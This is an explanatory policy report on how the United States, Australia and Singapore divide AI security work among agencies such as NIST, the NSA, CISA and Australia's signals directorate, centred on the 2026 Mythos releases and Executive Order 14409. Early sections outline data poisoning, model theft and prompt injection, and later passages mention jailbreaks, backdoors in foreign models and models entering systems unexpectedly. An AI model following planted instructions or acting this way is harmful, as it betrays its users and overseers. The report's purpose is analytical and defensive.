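# Who is responsible for AI security: divided and centralised agencies in the United States, Australia and Singapore

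## What AI security covers and which government tasks it creates

AI security is the protection of AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse, and of everything else from attacks made with AI. Most governments started with the agencies they already had: an intelligence service that intercepts communications, a cyber security agency that looks after networks, a body that writes technical standards, and regulators for banks, hospitals and power companies. From late 2023 several of them added an institute that tests the most capable AI models. Countries have divided the new work among these bodies in different ways. The division matters most in cases such as the planned release of a model that can break into computer networks, because it determines whom the company calls, who tests the model, who warns hospitals and who can stop the release.

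A similar case arose in the United States in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Company officials said it had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026). Anthropic gave the model to a group of technology and security firms so that they could strengthen their defences (Nolan, 2026). By early June those firms had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some US agencies were using the model within two weeks of its unveiling. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, citing two people, that CISA did not have it at first, although CISA helps critical services defend themselves and is the agency best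 placed to warn a hospital. In June the government effectively banned two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, through an export control, which is a power under trade law (Defense One, 2026).

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

An attacker can target an AI system at several stages, from training to use. In data poisoning, the attacker adds malicious examples to the data a model learns from, so that the finished model misbehaves. In model theft, the attacker copies the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or works out details of them by querying the model many times. Prompt injection works because a chatbot receives its maker's instructions and outside text in one stream. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them when it processes that text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue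 of such attacks for the US standards body NIST, sorts them by stage and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

Ten years ago, AI security researchers mostly studied doctored images that fooled classifiers, which were usually small parts of larger products. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) traces how the meaning of AI security widened once general-purpose language models arrived, beginning with GPT-3 in 2020. The paper's own definition includes protecting model weights, testing whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, using AI for defence, and containing AI agents that might themselves turn malicious. The change is partly due to money, since the weights of a leading model represent billions of dollars of research and foreign intelligence services want them.

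Attacks that use AI don't depend on a flaw in the AI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives two examples from 2026 in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In February, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords, logging in with previously stolen credentials. In June, investigators described a laboratory in which a team of AI agents read security research, looked for new techniques and tested malicious code on one security product after another until it escaped detection. The February case is arguably more instructive for a government, because ordinary security practice would have closed the gaps the attacker relied on. Much of the defence against AI attacks is existing security work that has to be done faster.

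Defenders use the same abilities, as the 10,000 flaws show. NIST's December 2025 draft guide therefore splits the subject into three overlapping areas: securing AI systems, defending with AI, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

### Where AI safety ends and AI security begins

AI safety means preventing harm from an AI system's own behaviour, whether or not anyone attacks it. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish safety work, which protects the outside world from the system, from security work, which protects the system from people who mean to exploit it.

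Safety and security engineers measure risk differently. A safety engineer can estimate how often a failure occurs in normal use and try to lower the average, but a security engineer has to minimise the worst loss that an intelligent opponent can cause, because the opponent will look for the rare failure and repeat it. Qi and colleagues write that a fault that would occur by accident once in a million times may work every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. A model can therefore do well on a safety test and badly on a security test of the same guardrail, and a government that sees only one result will misjudge the model.

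In practice, AI safety and AI security overlap. Tricking a model into dropping its safeguards is a security failure, but it also becomes a safety failure if the model then helps the user hurt someone. A model that writes attack code for anyone who asks endangers outsiders, which looks more like a safety problem under Qi and colleagues' definition, though governments now mostly treat it as a security problem. As a result, institutes founded to work on AI safety now test models for hacking ability.

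Whether a task is called safety or security affects who does it. Qi and colleagues recall that the US Food and Drug Administration already had rules for managing the risks of medical devices, but manufacturers still overlooked security, and in 2014 the agency had to issue separate guidance to make them consider hackers. Congress followed with legislation in 2022. An AI agency whose founding document mentions only safety or only security could similarly overlook the other.

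### Six tasks

Whatever a government calls the subject, it has to assign six pieces of work.

| Task | What it consists of | In the case of the hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Learn who is attacking AI companies, or attacking with AI, and tell the targets | Tell the company which foreign services want to steal the model |
| Standards and guidance | Set out what counts as adequate protection | Tell the company how well it must lock the model up |
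| Model testing | Measure what a model can do in an attacker's hands and how easily its safeguards fail | Find out which networks it can break into |
| Defence of government and critical systems | Protect official networks and help essential services to protect theirs | Warn the hospitals and help them to repair flaws |
| Incident response | Take charge once an attack has succeeded | Contain the break-in and get the hospital working again |
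| Enforcement | Compel a company to act, or punish it | Delay or stop the release |

The table does not show which office a company should call first. That call does not belong to any one of the six tasks, so a government may assign them all and still leave companies unsure which office to contact.

Gekker and colleagues asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs. Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second for importance, and playbooks for incident response ranked third for value relative to effort. Only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the list. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests of AI models. Their disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could bring Irregular business, which are specifications for testing, audits, standards and public-private investment.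 Intelligence sharing and incident response are not on that list, which makes their high rankings more persuasive.

Testing depends on standards, but GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging how good a generative AI system is at attack or defence. Governments that test models must therefore also decide which results should cause alarm, and they can assign the testing and the decision to different offices. The United States has done roughly this. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) explained that the Commerce Department was already testing models before release, under a voluntary programme, when President Trump signed an order in June 2026. The order left the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models the new pre-release checks would cover.

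Defensive help is hard to extend to small organisations. A small hospital may employ nobody who would understand a technical bulletin that a large bank can act on the same day. The June order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and their repairs. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* noted that the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as intended beneficiaries.

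Enforcement differs from the other five tasks, which a government can perform largely by consent. The June order lets developers choose whether to give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) points out that the order also rules out reading the section on this access as authority for compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary scheme might become the basis for stronger measures. Within weeks of the order, the US government imposed an export control on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under a different part of the law.

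### The kinds of body that can hold them

A signals intelligence agency intercepts foreign communications and, in many countries, also protects the state's most secret networks. It is likely to be the first to know which foreign service is trying to steal a model, and it can handle material that a civilian office could not store. But it works in secret, so outsiders have trouble checking its judgement. It also has mixed motives. If it gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign systems, it can use the same flaws that a hospital needs repaired. When Mythos Preview appeared, US intelligence officials discussed how such tools might help both friendly and hostile forces, according to Defense One. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray considered it notable that the final word on covered models went to the head of an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body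 such as NIST.

A cyber security agency has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It deals with hospitals, councils and power companies every week, publishes most of what it knows, and has people who can help on the day of an attack. But it depends on others for early knowledge, as CISA's wait for Mythos Preview showed. Some countries address this by placing the cyber security agency inside the intelligence agency, which brings back the mixed motives.

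Standards bodies are good at building agreement. More than 6,500 people joined the group that helped NIST with its draft guide on AI and cyber security, which gives the guide a fair chance of being used. But the process took time. NIST issued a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop in April and meetings over the summer, and released a preliminary draft in December, with 45 days for comment and a further draft to follow. Mythos Preview arrived less than four months after the preliminary draft. Standards bodies also cannot make anyone comply. Vassilev and colleagues state in their catalogue that NIST's guidance is voluntary and has no force of law.

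The AI safety or security institute is the newest type. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) studied the first three, in the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. They found small technical offices inside government whose core work was testing advanced models and which had no regulatory powers. Because the institutes are small, they can move quickly and recruit researchers who would avoid an ordinary ministry. Having no regulatory powers keeps them out of political fights, but it also means they must negotiate for access to each model. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies agree partly because they fear tougher rules if they refuse. Critics say that the institutes are too specialised, that they repeat the work of standards bodies, and that closeness to the companies may make them less impartial. The last problem is hard to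 avoid because the institutes need the companies' permission to test their models.

A regulator can give orders and impose penalties, and over time this improves companies' security. CyberMaterial, summarising a 2026 survey of European sectors by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, reports that the firms that run financial markets rose a full band in security maturity in one year, largely because of a new EU law on digital resilience in finance. The same survey found that national authorities were short of the expertise and resources to supervise companies that manage other firms' IT. Legal powers are of little use to a regulator that cannot tell whether a company's answer is true, and very few regulators could yet assess a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

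### Fragmented and centralised are matters of degree

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which a single institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of issues. By this definition, having few agencies does not by itself make a country centralised. The paper places real arrangements along a spectrum, with world trade, under the World Trade Organization, near the centralised end and environmental treaties well towards the other. It covers international bodies, which have no government above them. Within a country, even a heavily divided system has a cabinet or a president who could in principle settle a dispute between agencies.

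"Divided" is a better word than "fragmented" for a system one has not yet judged, because "fragmented" usually implies criticism. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) uses "fragmentation" where more than one agency works on the same broad national need and there is room to improve the service. It uses "overlap" for agencies with similar goals, activities or beneficiaries, and "duplication" for agencies that do the same thing for the same people. It adds that having several agencies in one field can be appropriate, even beneficial, when the work is large or complex.

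A country can divide AI security by task, with one agency testing models and another responding to attacks. It can divide it by sector, leaving banks to the financial regulator and hospitals to the health department. It can also divide it by who owns the system, with one agency for military and intelligence networks, another for civilian ministries, and private companies mostly responsible for themselves. Most countries mix these schemes. If criminals use an AI tool to attack a military hospital, the case falls under all three, and either three agencies or none may respond.

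One minister or office can head any of these arrangements. *Building Effective Governance Frameworks for the Implementation of National Cybersecurity Strategies* (Sarri, Fernández Bascuñana and colleagues, 2023) reviews the literature on cyber security as a whole and reports a trend towards a lead authority. Governments set one up by founding a new body or enlarging an existing one; otherwise they extend the duties of several ministries. The paper argues for clear roles because without them mandates overlap and nobody is accountable for the result.

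That suggests asking, however many agencies there are, whether each of the six tasks has one body that must carry it out and is held responsible if it does not. Six agencies with one firm duty each would pass this test, but a single agency with wide permission to act and no obligation would fail. Two agencies with the same duty would also fail if each could plausibly say it had expected the other to act.

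Some work fails because no agency is responsible for it. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems highest for importance, and Gekker and colleagues note that no US office is currently responsible for extending existing deterrence plans to AI. Legislators can close such a gap by requiring governments to name a responsible body. EU law requires each member state to designate one or more authorities to manage large-scale cyber incidents and crises, as ENISA's *National Cyber Security Strategies* sets out. A state that names several must still decide which of them is responsible for a given hospital. The same rules require governments to give these authorities adequate resources, since a body can have a clear duty but lack the staff to carry it out.

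## How the United States divides the work between NIST, the NSA, CISA and the White House

The United States has no agency whose main job is AI security. Congress and several presidents divided responsibility for securing ordinary computers mostly according to who owns them, and the country has extended that division to AI.

### The split that is older than AI

NIST writes the security standards for civilian federal systems. Congress gave it that task in the Computer Security Act of 1987, after members objected to a 1984 presidential directive that had extended the NSA's authority to sensitive but unclassified government computers. The core standards are mandatory for civilian agencies but voluntary for companies.

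National security systems have their own rules. The House Republican Policy Committee's one-page briefing *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the legal definition, which covers any information system that the government runs, or has others run for it, for intelligence, for cryptologic work tied to national security or for commanding military forces, as well as equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. A 1990 directive set up an interagency Committee on National Security Systems to look after these systems and made the director of the NSA the "national manager" for their security.

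CISA, which Congress created in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must carry out. NIST has no such power. A 2021 directive, for instance, set deadlines for agencies to repair flaws that attackers were already exploiting. CISA cannot issue these directives to the Pentagon, intelligence services or private operators such as hospitals. With private operators, it relies on advice, free services and goodwill.

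A frontier model fits badly into this division of work. A private company builds and owns it, so neither NIST's mandatory standards nor CISA's directives bind the developer. Civilian and military agencies may buy the same model but have to secure it under different rules. The most likely victims of misuse are outside government. Each of the three agencies could therefore claim responsibility for part of AI security, and by the end of 2023 all three had done so.

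### NIST and its testing centre

In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI. An organisation that follows it decides who is responsible for risk, works out where a system could do harm, measures that risk and acts on the results. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's main web page on AI, lists a concept note for a version of the framework for critical infrastructure.

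NIST took on model testing in November 2023, when the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute there following an order by President Biden. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the institute remained. His administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and after 29 September 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

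NIST's access to models depends on agreements that companies can refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says these agreements let NIST examine major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting of the tests. It adds that some frontier developers had not signed. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The consultancy EY confirms that the May agreements cover access before release.

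The same Axios article reported that the White House's cyber office was working on a separate plan that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments could deploy them. That week, then, two parts of the administration were preparing to test the same companies' models. Trump's June order adopted neither plan unchanged.

CAISSI's present mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is broad for a small office. It is meant to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems. It leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for hidden backdoors and covert influence, helps to write security guidelines, and represents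 the United States abroad in arguments over standards and regulation.

The first of these roles covers only "unclassified" work, so a company's model could pass every CAISSI test without the company learning how it would score on tests that draw on what the intelligence agencies know. CAISSI is also the "primary point of contact" only for testing and joint research. Its mission statement does not name it as the place for a company to report a foreign spy discovered in its network.

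### The NSA's centre and its narrower mission

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023. The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center and sits within the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. According to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the centre's purpose is to promote the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military. It defines its subject as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which corresponds roughly to poisoned training data, hijacked behaviour and leaked secrets.

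The NSA's AI centre gives companies intelligence about what foreign governments are trying to do, which CAISI can't. It also gives laboratories and universities a way to work with the agency. But its published mission does not cover the safety of models on general sale or the protection of rural hospitals. Trump went well beyond the customers the centre was built to serve when he gave the NSA's director a say over which commercial models deserve special treatment.

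### CISA's reach and its reduced staff

CISA has the widest contact with the organisations that an AI-assisted attacker would probably hit. It shares warnings with operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals, scans their internet-facing systems on request and helps them after a break-in. Its November 2023 AI roadmap covered both its own use of AI and the protection of AI systems in critical infrastructure. The agency lost about a third of its workforce to dismissals, buyouts and early retirements in 2025, before the new hacking models appeared.

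Access to those models has been a second difficulty. CISA did not have Claude Mythos Preview in April, and *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reports that officials were still considering on 11 June whether to provide it. CISA would use the model to look for unknown flaws in federal agencies' networks. On 2 June, Trump had signed an order that required CISA to help others obtain such models.

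### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after the White House had shelved an earlier draft because officials and industry worried about its effect on innovation. The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its opening section calls for "coordinated action" across departments, and the rest distributes the work as follows. ("Department of War" is the administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense.)

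| Task | Who leads | Whom the leads must consult or work with | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | Nobody named | 2 July |
| Defend military systems | Secretary of War | Nobody named | 2 July |
| Issue directives to civilian agencies and widen access to defensive tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | Budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | 2 July |
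| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that find flaws | Budget office | National Cyber Director, CISA | 2 July |
| Expand hiring of cyber security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | Nobody named | 1 August |
| Build a classified benchmark and set the threshold for a covered frontier model | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, NIST | 1 August |
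| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, CISA, others from the Department of War | No separate date |
| Design a voluntary framework for access before release | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, NIST | 1 August |
| Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | Nobody named | None |

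The first three rows repeat the old division by ownership, with separate instructions for secret systems, the military and civilian agencies. CISA was given the most to do. It had 30 days to speed up the defence of civilian networks, set up or expand programmes that strengthen AI-enabled defensive tools, and open access to security tools for states, local authorities and small operators of critical infrastructure. Those tools could include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order added no money, so the whole programme depended on existing appropriations.

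Treasury's clearinghouse is the one new institution. Software companies, security firms and government agencies can now run AI models over the same code and find the same flaw within days of each other. The clearinghouse is meant to keep them from duplicating or disrupting each other's work. It first coordinates who scans what, then checks that reported flaws are real, and finally decides which repairs matter most and helps distribute them. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. Treasury is an odd choice because CISA already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, and the order doesn't explain the decision. Treasury has long worked with banks on cyber security, but local water utilities have had much less reason to deal with it.

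Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly lead the work on frontier models under Section 3 of the executive order. They must build a classified process for measuring how well a model can hack, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share assessments with developers and researchers as they see fit. Those they must consult include the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, compared the signed order with a May draft and found that the draft had left Commerce out of the consultation.

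NIST's role is smaller still in deciding whether a particular model falls under the framework. The order gives that decision to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Pentagon representatives. NIST is not on that list, although it houses the government's only civilian centre for testing frontier models. It is entitled to be heard on how the framework works, but the NSA's director can choose whether to ask for its opinion on individual models.

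The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA's director decides. It mentions the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a given model, or both. Most commentators read it as covering the label on individual models. On any reading, one official makes the final decision about a classified standard, which is the closest the order comes to concentrating responsibility in one place.

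The framework has three parts, all voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect the developer's secrets. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners", such as infrastructure operators, who receive the model early. This 30-day period comes before the release to those partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. BGR notes that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some people in industry wanted 14.

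Section 3 ends with the bar on compulsory licensing. The bar governs only how to interpret the powers in that section and does not reduce the government's powers under other laws.

The order directs the Attorney General to prosecute people who use AI to break in and CISA to strengthen defences, but it assigns nobody to take charge of the response once an AI-assisted attack has succeeded. Officials therefore have to rely on the general arrangements for cyber incidents. A 2016 presidential directive had divided those too, with the FBI leading the pursuit of the attacker, Homeland Security helping the victim, and the intelligence director's office coordinating what the government knew.

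### The memorandum for the national security agencies

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Its main aim is faster adoption of AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a push for closer partnerships with AI companies and an instruction to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them against foreign adversaries. The Department of War had already announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

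Protecting the companies themselves is the important part of the arrangement for AI security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretaries of defence and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director, acting through the agency's AI centre, are to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. They must consult the president's science adviser. The work could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical help. Neither CISA nor NIST appears in this summary, although data centres house privately owned computers and CISA has spent years advising the owners of such facilities.

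A developer in the summer of 2026 therefore had several official contacts. CAISSI handled unclassified testing, an interagency group led by Treasury, the NSA and CISA handled access before release, and the NSA's centre and three other national security bodies offered protection from spies. Treasury also wanted reports of software flaws. An established company with a Washington office can manage this, but a start-up whose model unexpectedly proves good at hacking might reasonably not know which agency to contact first.

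The Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model, so in July a company could not tell whether it was building one. The order also does not specify which organisation should do the technical work, including the benchmark, or with what resources. Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The voluntary scheme could also leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days were too short to find what matters. The Service also warned that if the scheme succeeded, the government's store of sensitive model details and vulnerability data would attract attackers.

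### Two releases before the framework existed

Officials had to deal with new models before they had finished writing the rules. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the directive came ten days after the order and three days after Fable 5's launch. It attributes the directive partly to a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way of getting past the model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

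The second case involved no formal order. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, quotes OpenAI's statement about the request. The statement refers only to "the U.S. government", without specifying an agency.

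The Center for American Progress argues that the two episodes together amount to licensing, because OpenAI had just seen the government remove a competitor's product from the market. That is plausible, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much this influenced the company. The think tank also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that Congress might need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model. It objects mainly to the lack of rules and of any way to go to court.

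In the first episode, the compulsory power came from the Commerce Department, which Executive Order 14409 lists only as a body to consult. Export controls belong to a different part of Commerce from NIST, so the department was both the government's friendliest contact for AI companies and the one that could shut them down. An official who read only the order would have expected the NSA or CISA to hold that power, but neither did.

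### What officials delivered by August

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials briefed selected companies the next day and said they didn't plan to publish the framework. The order had classified the benchmark and restricted circulation of the threshold but had not classified the framework, so withholding it was the officials' choice.

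Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees have access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the planned release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to change the model. Various officials take part in the review, and no single office runs it.

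The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download and which include some of the strongest Chinese systems. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a Washington lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework was never the right tool for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, since it depends on developers who want to cooperate. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August briefing that they might extend it to open models. An extension would be difficult to apply to a foreign company, and a review before release achieves little once somebody has posted the weights.

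Secrecy also discourages participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some people in industry feared companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about. De Mooy, a policy consultant, put the number of organisations with early access at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria for choosing these trusted partners. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, and neither the UK nor the EU commented.

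The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) reviewed the remaining unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, so the two pieces represent one critic's view. Advocacy groups had asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan wanted oversight moved to a civilian agency (quoted in Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

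Less public information is available about the tasks due in July. The White House's August statement covered only the framework. The Congressional Research Service, writing a week after the July deadline, listed the clearinghouse and CISA's directives with their due dates but did not record either as complete. The Center for American Progress called the framework the last action the order required but gave no details of the earlier ones. For a small hospital, the July tasks matter more than the framework because the clearinghouse and CISA's programmes are the parts of the order that would give it practical help.

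### An accord and a task force

On 29 September, Trump and six developers signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. An executive order of the same day made "super intelligence" the official term for AI across federal agencies, according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026). This order led to the new names at NIST and the NSA.

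It also contained no dates. Those came on 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the results. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The controls should prevent models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

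These deadlines concern AI safety more than AI security, since they deal with what a model does unprompted. They also move part of the testing out of government. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the 31 December deadline applies only to hiring one, with no date set for finishing the audit. None of the five commitments gives CAISSI, the NSA or CISA a role.

The officials at that meeting belong to the newest body in the system, the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that is to coordinate federal work on AI. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it. It reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Trump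 names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan identifies these three as vice chairs and adds that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, attended in December.

The appointment gives Clayton a role well outside intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes him as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The task force coordinates other agencies and has not taken over their work. Its existence suggests the White House thought the June arrangements needed someone in charge, though the order had already given the National Cyber Director a part in most of its shared tasks.

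The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the report would be due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned the president's outside science advisers to study cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control of models and accountability for them.

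CISA has been absent from the White House AI task force's public plans. Geller (2026) noted this on 5 October in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, and the agency was still absent four weeks later. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Operators have no public sign that the agency they already deal with has a say in the plans, though its staff may well be advising the task force's members privately.

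The absence became harder to explain on 12 November, when the task force discussed how to persuade infrastructure operators to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Congress had passed a law in 2022 that makes CISA the recipient of operators' reports of serious cyber incidents. Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that a separate law, which underpins the sharing of cyber threat information, was due to expire in December 2026. That law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share such information, and only Congress can renew it.

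### CAISSI's vacant post and its unpublished evaluations

While the White House added a coordinator, the centre that tests models lost two directors. The administration hired one in April 2026 and dismissed them within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director and that the centre's funding is $10 million a year.

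Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear that political officials could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president would bring the centre attention and perhaps money. Both could happen. Under the reported arrangement, the staff answer formally to NIST and informally to the White House, so a company that disputes a test result can't easily tell which of them could change it.

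The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations of models, and accounts differ on when. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told the centre to stop within days of the June order. Yet NIST's page for the centre carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that Z.ai released on 16 June, two weeks after Trump signed the order. Either the instruction came later than De Mooy's account implies, or it did not at first apply to Chinese models. By August, members of Congress were asking about the missing reports.

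CAISSI stopped publishing its findings on particular AI systems but continued to issue general guidance on managing them, including in October and November 2026. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The loss is greatest for open models. The unpublished framework does not cover them, so CAISSI's evaluations were the main official source from which a bank or a hospital could learn whether a Chinese model it had downloaded was safe to use.

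## How Australia divides the work between its signals directorate, Home Affairs and the AI Safety Institute

Australia divides responsibility for AI security among three organisations under three ministers. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which intercepts foreign communications and contains the Australian Cyber Security Centre, is in the defence portfolio. It gives technical advice and helps the victims of attacks. The Department of Home Affairs writes the security rules that government departments must follow and administers the law on critical infrastructure. The Australian AI Safety Institute (Australian AISI), which tests models, belongs to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. None of the three has a clear power to delay the release of a frontier model, and nearly all the companies that build such models are foreign.

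### ASD advises and Home Affairs sets the rules

The Intelligence Services Act 2001 gives ASD the job of helping to secure electronic information as well as collecting intelligence. ASD takes reports of attacks, helps the victims and warns organisations that may be attacked next. In the year to June 2026 it responded to 1,524 incidents, 20% more than the year before, and sent more than 4,400 notifications of possibly malicious activity, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Says AI Could Shorten the Time Needed to Exploit Cyber Flaws* (2026). It also publishes advice on AI for security specialists, and has warned security chiefs that a badly designed AI system can itself let attackers in, for example because it has more access than it needs or acts on untrusted input (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

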